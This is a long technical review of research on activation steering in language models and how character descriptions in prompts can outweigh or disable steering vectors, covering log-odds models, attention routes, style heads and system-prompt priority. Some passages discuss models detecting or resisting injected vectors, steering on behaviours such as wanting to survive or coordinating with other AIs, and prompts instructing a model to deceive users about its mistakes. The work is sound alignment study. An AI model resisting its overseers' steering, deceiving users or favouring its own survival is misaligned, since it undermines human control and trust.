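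Bhandari and colleagues used neutral prompts so that any change in personality would come from the vector. They found that steering one trait also moved others, often by as much. In Llama 3 8B, they compared steering towards high and low openness on a judge's five-point scale. Openness differed by 3.1 points, and neuroticism by 3.5 in the opposite direction. After they removed all overlap between the five trait vectors, the differences were still 2.9 and 3.0.

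Feng and colleagues were more optimistic. In their controlled test, a compassion vector changed agreeableness about nine times as much as it changed extraversion. The two findings are compatible, because that test covered only one pair of traits and the largest side effects in Llama mostly involved neuroticism. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* gives another reason for caution, since its Big Five vectors were almost at right angles to begin with and removing the remaining overlap barely changed behaviour.

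The nearly perpendicular directions that Frising and Balcells found therefore don't guarantee that their extraversion vector affected only extraversion. All ten statements in their forced-choice test were about extraversion, so the test could not detect whether the vector also made the model more anxious or less agreeable while the description kept its extraversion unchanged.

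## Prompt and vector as evidence that adds up

The simplest explanation of the override is that the vector still has an effect, but the description has a larger one in the opposite direction. If the description lowers the log-odds of introverted answers by 8, a vector that raises them by 4 makes no visible difference. This explanation assumes that the effects of prompts and vectors add up. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues tested that assumption in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025, revised March 2026).

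### Prior and evidence

They treat a model's answers as if they came from weighing two hypotheses, that the speaker is a certain persona or that it isn't. Bayes' rule gives the odds of the persona once some text has come in:

odds after the text = odds before the text × (probability of the text from the persona / probability of the text otherwise)

Suppose the odds in favor of a persona start at 1 to 100, and the text is 1,000 times as likely with that persona as without it. Multiplying the two gives odds of 10 to 1. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum, where the prior (−4.6) plus the evidence (6.9) equals 2.3.

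In this account, the prompt supplies evidence and steering changes the prior. If a persona corresponds to a direction, adding a given multiple of that direction shifts the persona's log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains, while the prompt's evidence accumulates as the text gets longer. The term "prior" isn't essential, since the added constant has the same effect whatever it is called. The main claim is that the prompt and the vector both contribute to the log-odds, and neither changes how much the other contributes.

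### The joint equation

Bigelow and colleagues write the sum as

log-odds = am + b + γN^(1−ρ)

Here m is their symbol for the steering strength α, and m = 1 adds the raw difference in means. The term am is the kα of the S-shaped curve. The constant b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples. N is the number of examples of the persona in the prompt, and the last term is the evidence they provide. (The paper calls the exponent α, so ρ replaces it here.)

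If every example counted equally, the evidence would be proportional to N. Earlier work had found diminishing returns, so they assume that the nth example contributes A/n^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1. Adding up the first N contributions gives approximately

A × N^(1−ρ) / (1 − ρ) = γN^(1−ρ), where γ = A / (1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, it takes four times as many examples to double the evidence.

The probability of an answer that fits the persona is p = σ(log-odds). One equation in the paper has a minus sign inside σ, which would make the persona less likely with every example. The data and the rest of the derivation require a positive sign. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) also uses the positive sign when it fits the same kind of curve to a different task, learning the structure of a graph from examples.

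The model switches to the persona where the log-odds cross zero. Setting the sum to zero and solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = (−(am + b) / γ)^(1/(1−ρ))

This applies when am + b is negative. Otherwise the model favours the persona before it has seen any examples. With the invented constants a = 2, b = −8, γ = 2 and ρ = 0.5, the crossover moves as follows:

| Steering strength m | Log-odds without examples | Examples needed to cross zero |
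| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | −10 | 25 |
| 0 | −8 | 16 |
| 1 | −6 | 9 |
| 2 | −4 | 4 |

Each unit of steering adds 2 to the log-odds, but the number of examples it replaces depends on how many are already in the prompt. Near the crossover, a small change in either the prompt or the vector can flip the answer.

### How well the sum predicts behaviour

The main experiments used five personas that chat models rarely adopt by themselves: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 statements, and the model had to answer whether a given statement was something it would say. The answer that fitted the persona was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half. Before the question, the prompt contained up to 128 exchanges in which every answer fitted the persona.

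Bigelow and colleagues added a difference-in-means vector at the single layer where it worked best and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly. For each combination of steering strength and number of examples, they averaged over 100 random sequences of examples. They then fitted the four constants to the 725 averages for each persona in each model. To test the fit, they left out a few neighbouring strengths at a time and predicted the averages at those strengths from the rest.

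| Model | Correlation with held-out probabilities | Correlation with observed crossover points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The equation has only four constants and was fitted to 725 averages, so such a close fit is unlikely to be an accident. It also fit the results from Llama 3.1 70B well, again with a correlation of 0.98, although that model took on the personas after only a few examples. For traits the models show readily, such as an interest in science, the correlation was 0.87.

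The negative strengths come closest to the Big Five experiment, because the examples pulled towards the persona while the vector pushed away from it. Steering against the examples delayed the switch to the persona, but once the prompt was long enough, nearly all answers fitted the persona at every strength in the range where the equation holds. The equation predicts this. With the invented constants, 128 examples bring the log-odds to 14.6, and steering at m = −3 lowers them to 8.6, which still gives the persona's answer more than 99.9% of the time.

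But we can learn little about that region from the high correlations, because they compare probabilities, and log-odds of 14.6 and 8.6 both correspond to practically 100%. If the vector had stopped working altogether after 100 examples, the correlation would hardly have changed. The experiment is good evidence that the effects of prompt and vector add up when they are about equally strong, but it is weak evidence about what the vector does once the prompt's effect is much stronger.

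The equation describes averages across questions. Individual questions have their own starting points and slopes, and Tan and colleagues found that on some questions a vector shifts answers in the wrong direction. Results from a test with only ten statements could therefore differ quite a bit from the average curve.

The sum fails in a different way when steering is very strong. At strengths well beyond the range where the equation held (−3 to 3 for the first three personas, −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two), the share of answers that fitted the persona drifted to 50%, even after very long prompts. A model that answered "Yes" to every question would also score 50%. So a strong enough vector can stop the examples from affecting the answers without making the model behave like the opposite persona.

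### From examples to a description

Frising and Balcells put a character description in the prompt, while the equation uses the number of examples, but the two are more similar than they sound. If the extrovert's description had the same form as Tony Soprano's, it contained ten statements of the kind the test asked about. A model of similar size needed only a few examples to take on a persona.

*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, gives more direct evidence about Llama 3.3 70B, the model in the Big Five study. The researchers filled the prompt with harmless biographical questions and answers about Adolf Hitler that never named him. As they added facts, the share of answers in which the model identified as Hitler rose along an S-shaped curve, well fitted by the same equation. It passed 50% at about six facts and was close to 100% by 15.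 Sets of facts that didn't point to one well-known character, such as the names of German cities, produced almost no change of persona. The fictional characters in the Big Five study were easy to recognise, so their descriptions may have influenced the model more than their statements about extraversion would alone.

The effects of other kinds of text also add up, but less exactly. *Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) found that separate pieces of a prompt contribute roughly additively to the log-odds, with a median R² of about 0.75. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), two cues in one prompt changed the answers of three models by only about two-thirds of the sum of their separate effects. That study measured changes in the wording of the answers, not log-odds, but it is still a reason to expect that a description's 50 explanations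 count for less than 50 times one explanation.

The model's own answers may also become evidence. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), a model was given text it had written in a role, once under the original role prompt and once under a plain assistant prompt. It assigned the text a lower probability under the assistant prompt, but the gap narrowed over the course of the text. The paper offers a speculative Bayesian interpretation, in which each word shifts the model from the Assistant towards the role. If so, each extraverted statement the model picked in the forced-choice test became another example for the next choice, which gave the description a further advantage.

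### Outweighed or disabled

With the equation, we can ask more precisely whether a character description outweighs the vector or disables it. The vector is outweighed if it shifts the log-odds as much as it would without the description, but not far enough to change the answer, and disabled if it no longer shifts them.

Take invented numbers again. Without a description, introverted answers start at log-odds of −2. The vector has a slope of k = 1, so steering at α = 4 raises them to 2, a probability of 0.88. An extroverted description then adds −8. If the vector is merely outweighed, the results are:

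| Prompt | Log-odds at α = 0 | Log-odds at α = 4 | Probability at α = 0 | Probability at α = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No description | −2 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Extroverted description | −10 | −6 | 0.00005 | 0.0025 |

With the description in the prompt, steering makes introverted answers more than 50 times as likely, but they still appear only once in 400 samples. To make them the more likely choice, α would have to exceed 10. If the text turns to gibberish at α = 5, the description overrides the vector at every usable strength, even though the vector itself is unchanged.

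If the description disabled the vector, the log-odds would stay at −10 for every α. The chosen answers would be the same as if the description only outweighed the vector. A researcher can distinguish the two cases by measuring the log-odds at several strengths, with and without the description. An outweighed vector has the same slope k in both conditions, while a disabled one has a slope near zero under the description. The description could also reduce the slope only partly. With k = 0.25, the log-odds in the example would rise only from −10 to −9, and reversing the answer would take a strength of 40.

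The distinction matters in practice, because more strength at the same place can help only if the description merely outweighs the vector.

Frising and Balcells did not publish log-odds, but Panickssery and colleagues gave average answer probabilities for Llama 2 13B Chat under system prompts that asked for a behaviour or for its opposite. Converting those averages gives the approximate shift in log-odds when α goes from 0 to 1, in units of the raw difference in means. The table has four of their seven behaviours:

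| Behaviour | No system prompt | Prompt for the behaviour | Prompt for the opposite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wanting to survive | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Accepting changes to itself | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

In the first two rows, the effects of the prompt and the vector appear to simply add. In the last row, the contrary prompt removes most of the vector's effect, so addition can't fully explain the results, even in one model with one kind of vector. The figures are rough because each comes from averages over 50 questions. The contrary prompts were also weak. None of them lowered the average probability of the behaviour by more than 9 percentage points, a far smaller effect than that of a 2,000-word character description.

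In a newer model, a vector kept most of its slope under persona prompts. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, fitted a vector to predict which tasks Gemma 3 27B prefers as the default Assistant. They then gave the model pairs of tasks, adding the vector to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the other's. Between the lowest and highest strengths, the probability of choosing the first task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99 without a persona prompt, and from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average under six personas, one of them evil. The log-odds therefore rose by roughly 9 without a persona and 6 with one. Most of the personas presumably had no strong view on the tasks, though, so the prompt was rarely as one-sided as the extrovert's description.

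A long prompt doesn't by itself stop a vector from working either. In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, Fan (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B descriptions of 100 real people, each about 2,000 words long. Fan made a vector by taking the average activation over people's accounts of feeling grateful and subtracting the average over their accounts of their morning routines. Adding the vector raised the gratitude that the model reported on a questionnaire, and adding it at greater strength raised it further. When the added vector had a length of about 2.7 at each of three layers, the model reported as much gratitude as it did after writing about a grateful memory of its own.

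This is close to the control the Big Five study lacked, a long description that doesn't contradict the vector. It suggests that the content of the extrovert's description mattered more than its length. The comparison isn't exact, because Fan added the vector at every token, including those of the description.

### Where the sum may fail

If the outcome depends only on the relative sizes of the prompt's and vector's effects, the vector should sometimes override the prompt. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) steered three models towards one programming language or library while the prompt specified another, and steering often competed with the instruction or overrode it. Steering worked best for common choices such as Python and TensorFlow and was weaker for rare ones such as CuPy, as expected if rare choices start from lower log-odds.

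Prompts and vectors that agree should also add up. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) combined role prompts for occupations such as corporate lawyer with matching vectors in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Wherever the text stayed coherent, the share of answers fully in role was 5 to 8 percentage points higher than with the prompt alone. Over 30-turn conversations, however, the advantage in Qwen faded until the combination did no better than the prompt alone. If the vector added a constant shift in log-odds, the combination should have stayed ahead, unless the role had become so weak by then that the shift had little visible effect.

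Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested only concepts with two sides, the persona and everything else, except in one task with three answers. The equation still did well on that task, but results may differ on a personality test with a five-point scale. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, adding a straight-line vector for a concept with many ordered values made the output jump from one end to the other, skipping the values between. The equation would fail altogether for Hewitt's vectors, which steer towards different tasks at different strengths.

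They also used only differences in means, and the type of vector can matter. In *Stories in Space*, a follow-up on how Llama 3.1 8B rates the emotions in a story, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) found that adding a probe direction at one layer did not change the ratings, because the next few layers removed its effect. Probe directions did change the ratings when added across a span of layers, while a difference in means worked from a single layer. So the model can disable a vector even without a contrary prompt. This is a less likely explanation for the Big Five result, because Frising and Balcells added their probe directions at every layer, and the directions worked when there was no description.

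Steering had no clear effect on the personas in another model, Phi-4-mini. The model may represent personas non-linearly, or the vectors may have been poor.

The equation assumes that a vector always pushes the same way, and this is the assumption that fits the evidence least well. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) made a vector from correct and incorrect answers and added it to Gemma 3 4B on two sets of questions, one about social bias and one about safety. The vector favoured whichever answer was already more probable, even when that answer was incorrect. If personality vectors behaved like this, an extraverted description could reverse a push towards introversion, rather than just outweigh it, by making the extraverted answers dominant. The slope k under that description would then be negative.

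## How prompts and added vectors travel through the model

The additive account compares only how much the description and the vector each shift the log-odds. A second group of explanations concerns how their effects reach the answer. The model reads the description through attention at every layer and for every new word, while a vector enters only where the researcher adds it. Even a strong vector could therefore fail because it is added in the wrong place.

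### Tracing both routes

Suppose the system prompt describes an extrovert, the user's message lists ten statements, and a researcher adds a vector for introversion at the last prompt token, as Frising and Balcells did.

1. The model computes keys and values for every token of the description at each of its 80 layers and caches them. Attention only looks backwards, so a vector added after the description can't change any of them.
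2. The model computes the first word of its answer from the activation of the last prompt token. That activation contains the vector, and the attention heads add information from the description to it. This is the only word on which the vector acts directly.
3. For every later word, the model starts from the token it has just written, whose activation doesn't contain the vector. The heads can draw on the whole description again at every layer. The vector has left only two traces, the first word (if the vector changed it) and the altered keys and values at one position.

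That stored trace can be faint. As a rough example with invented numbers, suppose a head gives 30% of its attention to the description and 1% to the steered token. If all the values have the same length and the description's values all point towards extraversion, the description contributes 30 times as much to the head's output as the steered token does. Raising α helps only up to a point, because the stored keys and values hardly change once αv dominates the rescaled activation.

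These traces were enough to reverse the model's choices when nothing opposed them. With a character description in the prompt, adding the vector at that one position may not change the later words at any strength. The description would then appear to override the vector, even without a rule that ranks instructions above vectors.

Adding the vector at every generated token would reach the later words directly. Another option is to edit the cache. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) changes the stored keys and values once to make small models reason more like larger ones, and describes this as more stable than steering activations during generation. The edit changes the stored numbers directly, so the rescaling step doesn't limit its size. A single intervention can evidently last if enough of it reaches later words.

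### How unevenly a prompt acts

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured what a prompt adds at each token. They had a model write a reply under a prompt that asked for a trait such as sycophancy. They then ran the same reply through the model with and without that prompt, and subtracted the activations:

Δ = h (with the prompt) − h (without the prompt)

In this sense every prompt is a form of activation steering, with Δ as the added vector. A constant vector could reproduce the prompt's effect exactly only if Δ had the same direction and length at every token, but its length varied a lot. Δ was large at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could either become sycophantic or avoid it, and very small at many other tokens. In some layers the prompt added almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question.

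They then built a steering method that can vary in the same way. It replaces h with

h + α λ(h) v, where λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

The function λ computes the steering strength for each token from its current activation. When w · h + b is negative, λ is zero and the token's activation doesn't change. Heyman and Vandeputte trained v, w and b to make the steered activations match those the prompt produced.

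The table shows how strongly the answers expressed a trait, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the steered text was as coherent as the prompted text. Each score is an average over evil, sycophancy and making up facts.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
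| Trained vector, strength set per token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors, strength set per token, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Heyman and Vandeputte stress the benefit of setting the strength per token, which raised scores by 9 to 25 points when steering at a single layer. But steering at every layer helped more, raising the scores of constant vectors by 35 to 41 points. With all layers steered, setting the strength per token made little difference. A prompt's effect does vary from token to token, but a constant vector doesn't have to copy that variation to work as well as a prompt.

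Frising and Balcells steered at every layer, but their method differed from the strong methods in this table in two ways. They steered only a single token, and they used regression to fit their vectors to predict trait scores, whereas Heyman and Vandeputte trained theirs to reproduce the effect of a prompt. The comparison doesn't show which difference matters when the prompt contains a character description, because the prompt never opposed the vector in this test.

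### Steering through attention

If prompts act through attention, adding a vector there might work better. *Improving Activation Steering* (2026) presents a method based on this idea, called Gated Cropped Attention-Delta steering (GCAD). GCAD records what a system prompt contributes to the output of the attention layers and adds that contribution back when the prompt is absent. A gate sets the strength of the addition for each token.

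In long conversations, steering every generated token makes the text less coherent from turn to turn, even if the first answer looked fine. The altered keys and values stay in the cache. In the next turn, new tokens attend to them and also have the steering vector added again, so the disturbance builds up. A system prompt caused no such decline under the same conditions, so the length of the conversation wasn't the cause.

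In Qwen 2.5 7B, standard steering lowered coherence by an average of 18.6 points over the conversation, while GCAD lowered it by 1.9. At the tenth turn, trait expression was 93.1% with GCAD and 78.0% with standard steering. These gains are large, but they can't be attributed to the attention route alone, because GCAD also changes the size and timing of the addition. The experiment measured how well a trait lasts, but didn't test whether it survives a contrary description.

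An added vector also alters a steered token's queries, which can draw attention away from important parts of the prompt. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik argue in *Don't Lose Focus* that this is a main reason steering harms reasoning and retrieval. Suppose a head gives 40% of its attention to a character description, and the vector lowers the attention score of every description token by 2 but leaves the other scores unchanged. Softmax multiplies the weight of the description tokens by e^(−2), or about 0.14, then rescales all the weights to sum to one. The description's share falls to about 8%.

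A vector could thus weaken a description's influence without pushing the answer in any particular direction, or strengthen that influence if the matches improved. Luo and colleagues designed a method that protects the model's reasoning by keeping attention on a few important tokens unchanged. If those tokens included a persona description, the method would presumably also protect the description's influence.

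### A few heads that carry style

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads through which a persona prompt takes effect. They compared system prompts that asked for one of six traits, including evil, humour and chronic helplessness, with neutral prompts. For each head, they took the difference between its average output under the two kinds of prompt, then measured how much that difference contributed to the difference in the whole attention layer's output.

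The same three heads in each model ranked highest for every trait. They are in layer 20 of Qwen 2.5 7B and layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B, and Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads. To test whether a persona needs such heads, they set the heads' output to zero in Qwen while still requesting the trait in the system prompt. The trait score dropped sharply, but the text stayed coherent. Zeroing random heads didn't lower the score. The test covered the strongest heads in layers 15, 19 and 20, so the persona depended on somewhat more than the three heads in layer 20.

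They also set vectors against persona prompts, which few of the studies of these routes have done. With a system prompt that asked for a trait, they subtracted the trait's vector at different places and scored how well this suppressed the trait while the text stayed coherent. A score of 100 is best. These are the results for two of the personas in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Where they subtracted the vector | Humorous | Helpless |
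| --- | --- | --- |
| Residual stream after the feed-forward part | 40.7 | 63.6 |
| Residual stream after attention | 94.0 | 94.1 |
| Output of the whole attention layer | 89.1 | 95.3 |
| Style modulation heads only | 100.0 | 99.4 |

So subtracting a vector can suppress a persona specified in the system prompt, but whether it does can depend on where in the model the vector is subtracted. Moving the subtraction to just after attention produced most of the gain, and restricting it to the three heads added another 5 to 6 points.

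Izawa and colleagues describe their method as intervening at the source of the persona. But a head's output is multiplied by a fixed matrix and added to the residual stream, so adding a constant to the output of three heads has exactly the same effect as adding one particular constant vector to the residual stream right after attention. Their results show that this vector works better than the usual one, probably because, as they also suggest, less of it is unrelated to the trait, but they don't show that it has to be added at the heads.

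The prompts in this test were instructions to show a trait, not long descriptions of a person. The heads may also be harder to isolate in a large model. Izawa and colleagues found them spread over several layers in Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. Llama 3.3 70B is larger still, so a persona prompt may affect its answers through many heads.

### More than one direction

A description may also act along directions that the steering vector doesn't cover. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, tested this for beliefs by telling models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models answered that 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed in 1500 were true, compared with 3% to 6% without it.

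Ghosh fitted probes that predict from an activation whether the model treats a statement as true. Under the persona, the probe readings for the old falsehoods moved towards "true" along with the answers. But removing the truth direction from the activations shrank the persona's effect on the answers by only 0 to 13%, so movement along that direction explains little of the effect. Ghosh then tried a probe at the position where the model gives its answer. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect.

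Most of the persona's influence on the answers therefore passed through something the probes did not capture. Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect in these models but less certain of the mechanism. He tested only linear probes.

The extraversion vectors of Frising and Balcells were probe directions too. If a character description works in the same way, it could lower or raise an activation's extraversion reading, and steering could move the reading back while most of the description's effect on the answer remained. Unlike in the earlier case, the extraversion vectors changed the model's choices when the prompt had no description, so the later layers must respond to them. The description could have led to the same answer in other ways.

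Heyman and Vandeputte found a related limit with instructions about format, such as how many sections to write. For several types of instruction, training barely brought the steered activations closer to the prompted ones. They infer that a single direction per layer can't represent what the prompt does in those cases. Gemma 2 9B followed 72% of the format instructions with the best steering method and 86% with prompting. Part of that gap arises simply because a vector for "write a given number of sections" can't specify the number. Combining steering with the prompt raised the rate to 93%, so the two did not interfere with each other when they agreed.

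A trait such as extraversion is less specific than an exact number of sections. In Heyman and Vandeputte's main comparison, steering with just one direction per layer matched prompting for all three traits. But a 2,000-word description contains much more than one trait, and several of its details could lead the model to the same extraverted answer.

### Whether the system slot matters

Frising and Balcells put the character description in the system prompt, which models learn in training to treat differently from the user's text. The description might have overridden the steering because it was in the system prompt. Studies of conflicting instructions test how much priority models give to the system prompt.

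In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions. A program can check whether a model followed each one. They gave eight models one instruction in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. For comparison, they also put both in the same message to measure how often a model follows each instruction when neither gets priority from its placement.

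The models fell into three groups. Some followed an instruction more often when it came from the system prompt, some followed it about equally often wherever it appeared, and others followed the system prompt less often than the comparison predicted. Llama 3.1 8B was the most extreme of the third group, following the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts.

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, had found much the same in that model and traced it to the attention heads. Zeng calculated how much each of two conflicting instructions contributed, through attention, to the score of the first word in the answer. When one instruction was in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, the system prompt's instruction contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5% of prompts. When both were in the user's message and one came with a remark that most people agreed with it, that instruction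 contributed at least as much as the other in 71% of prompts.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues used the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to predict which of two conflicting instructions it would follow. Their accuracy was 97%, which was 17 percentage points higher than that of predictions based only on facts about the prompt. They then averaged four directions found in the activations, and steering with the average at layer 12 raised obedience to the system prompt from 13% to 53%. Directions chosen mainly for how well they separated the two outcomes steered poorly, as often happens when good probes are used as steering vectors.

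Zeng also tried to make the model more obedient by adding a vector, calculated as the average activation in conflicts about social consensus minus the average in system–user conflicts. The vector seemed to make the model follow instructions more closely, whoever gave them. The evidence is thin because it comes from one question about the capital of China, asked with different word limits, and random vectors sometimes had similar effects.

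These studies don't suggest that a system prompt automatically outranks other influences on a model. They can't rule it out for Llama 3.3 70B, which is much larger than the model in which Zeng traced the conflict. But they concern two texts that disagree, and in the Big Five experiment the user's message didn't contradict the character description. The description could have overridden the steering from anywhere in the prompt. Repeating the test with the description in the user's message would show whether placing it in the system prompt made a difference.

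The results of Balp-Straffon and colleagues suggest another way to steer against a description: a researcher could push the model to give less weight to the system prompt instead of pushing it towards introversion. Their vector changed which of two instructions the model followed, and it did not need to represent the content of either. They used simple instructions, so we don't yet know whether this works on a persona.

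### Whether later layers push back

Several researchers describe the later layers as resisting a steering vector. *Improving Activation Steering* reports that standard steering in the residual stream meets "downstream resistance", while GCAD's smaller changes fit better with what the later layers compute.

Heyman and Vandeputte compared how steering and a prompt for the same trait changed a model's activations, and expressed the gap between the two changes as a fraction of the prompt's effect. An unsteered model has a gap of 1 because it has none of the prompt's effect. When they steered a single layer of Llama 3.2 3B, the gap jumped above 1 at that layer, so the steered activation was further from the prompted one than the unsteered activation was. In later layers the gap fell below 1.

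They interpret this as a partial return to the model's default behaviour. The later layers did more than cancel the vector, though. Simply removing it would have returned the gap to 1, but the gap fell below 1, so in this case those layers made the vector's crude effect more like that of a real prompt. If the prompt described the opposite character, the description would also influence those layers, and nobody has published this measurement for that situation.

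Recovery from steering is easier to see when a model corrects itself in its answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday things, such as how to organise a closet, while adding a vector for an unrelated topic at every generated token. Llama 3.3 70B, the model in the Big Five study, sometimes interrupted itself. With a vector for body positions, it began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation. It restarted in 7.4% of its answers and improved in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in fewer than 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart.

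Most of this self-correction probably comes from the model responding to the text it has already written. McKenzie and colleagues took the beginnings of off-topic answers and gave them to the unsteered model as the start of its answer. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these corrections succeeded. In a matched comparison, the steered model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of the corrections succeeded. The model can therefore correct an off-topic answer without detecting the vector.

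What happens after a restart is harder to explain. While still steering, McKenzie and colleagues scored how relevant the continuation was:

| What came before the steered continuation | Relevance score |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 8.7 |
| An on-topic passage of the same length as the correction | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

On-topic text helped the model stay on topic, but only about half as much as the model's own correction did. The correction may be more effective as text, or it may trigger some further process. Switching off 26 internal features linked to self-correction reduced successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8% of answers, so those features play a small part in recovery.

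An instruction in the prompt had a much larger effect. When McKenzie and colleagues told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. A prompt can therefore make a model recover from steering more often even when it doesn't describe a character.

Recovery at these rates can't explain why a description held over the whole usable range. But the control with the unsteered model is relevant to the Big Five test, in which Frising and Balcells steered only the last prompt token. After the first word, their model was in almost the same position as the unsteered model that was given a bad beginning, so there was little to stop it from returning to the description.

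Larger models may be harder to steer in general. McKenzie and colleagues cite Ali and colleagues (2025), who found that difference-in-means steering becomes less effective as models grow. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, reports a small test in Gemma 3 models. The writer made a vector from the words "owl" and "hawk" and tried to make the models say that the caracara, which is a falcon, is an owl. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The test used very few questions and one simple way of making vectors, and the writer suspects that larger models just store facts more redundantly. A model's answer about a known fact is also harder to change than its personality, which has no single correct answer.

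### Noticing an added vector

A model could in principle also resist steering by detecting it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, added vectors for concepts such as "London" at one prompt token and asked seven models whether anything had been injected. Without special training, the models detected between 0% and 8% of the vectors (1.7% for Llama 3 70B). After training on examples, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of vectors for new concepts, with no false positives.

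Detecting steering didn't help the trained models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, and each gave the wrong answer more often than its untrained version. Gemma 2 9B did so 14% of the time before training and 40% after. One reason is that strong steering often made the untrained models write nonsense, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the answer they were steered towards.

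Researchers have not settled whether models can detect injected concepts without such training. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated a year's worth of these experiments on many models and calls the results "fairly messy". He concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection, although the most promising candidates are models that only their developers can examine. It is therefore unlikely that Llama 3.3 70B kept to the extrovert's description because it had detected the vector.

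In one control, Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected one concept into the trained Gemma model while the system prompt mentioned another. The conflicting text made the vector harder to identify, but the model still named the injected concept in 70% of cases, compared with 89% when only the question mentioned a wrong concept. However, the model's task was to report the vector, and the system prompt only mentioned a concept. None of the experiments on recovery or detection asked a model to stay in character while a vector steered it away from that character.

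## Steering under a contrary persona prompt

Several experiments from 2026 tested a steering vector against a prompt that gave the model a different character. Two of them used Llama 3.3 70B, the model in the Big Five study, and in both, steering changed the model's behaviour despite the prompt.

### Honesty against an instruction to deceive

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) tests whether steering can undo the effect of system prompts that ask Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B to behave badly. In the honesty test, the prompt gives the model a role, such as code reviewer, and describes a mistake it made in an earlier session, for example missing a security flaw. The affected user then asks about the work. Each prompt has two versions that differ only in the closing instruction, which tells the model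 either to report truthfully or to deflect. In a second test, the prompt asks for dismissive replies to people in distress. A judge model scores the answers for honesty or compassion from 0 to 100, and separately for coherence.

To make the vectors, they averaged the activations over each answer and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the answer came from the good prompt or the bad one. The direction v is the fitted weight vector scaled to length one. In Llama, v pointed in almost the same direction as the difference in means, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 for honesty and 0.99 for compassion. The regression also gives a threshold m, the projection onto v at which the two prompts have equal predicted probability.

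The simplest of their three methods adds the same multiple of v to every token. The two new ones act only on tokens whose projection p falls below m:

Steer-to-Target-Projection: h becomes h + (s − p)v

Steer-to-Mirror-Projection: h becomes h + 2α(m − p)v

The target s is the average projection of the good answers plus α standard deviations. The target method moves every token below the threshold to the same point, however far below it was. The mirror method makes a larger correction for tokens further below the threshold, and at α = 1 it moves each one to its mirror image on the other side. With the invented values m = 0 and s = 3, and α = 1 for the mirror method, three tokens end up here:

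| Projection before | Fixed addition of 3 | Target method | Mirror method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −4 | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| −1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

If a harsher prompt lowers a token's projection by another 5, the projection is still 5 lower after a fixed addition. The target method removes that difference, and the mirror method more than reverses it. So at the steered layer, a prompt can't outweigh either of the new methods along v. The prompt can still affect the answer along other directions and through attention in later layers.

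The honesty test used much higher strengths than this example, with α = 36 for the target method and α = 4 for the mirror method. At α = 4, the mirror method moves a token from below the threshold to seven times as far above it. The value of 36 is less extreme than it sounds, because the standard deviation comes from averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens do.
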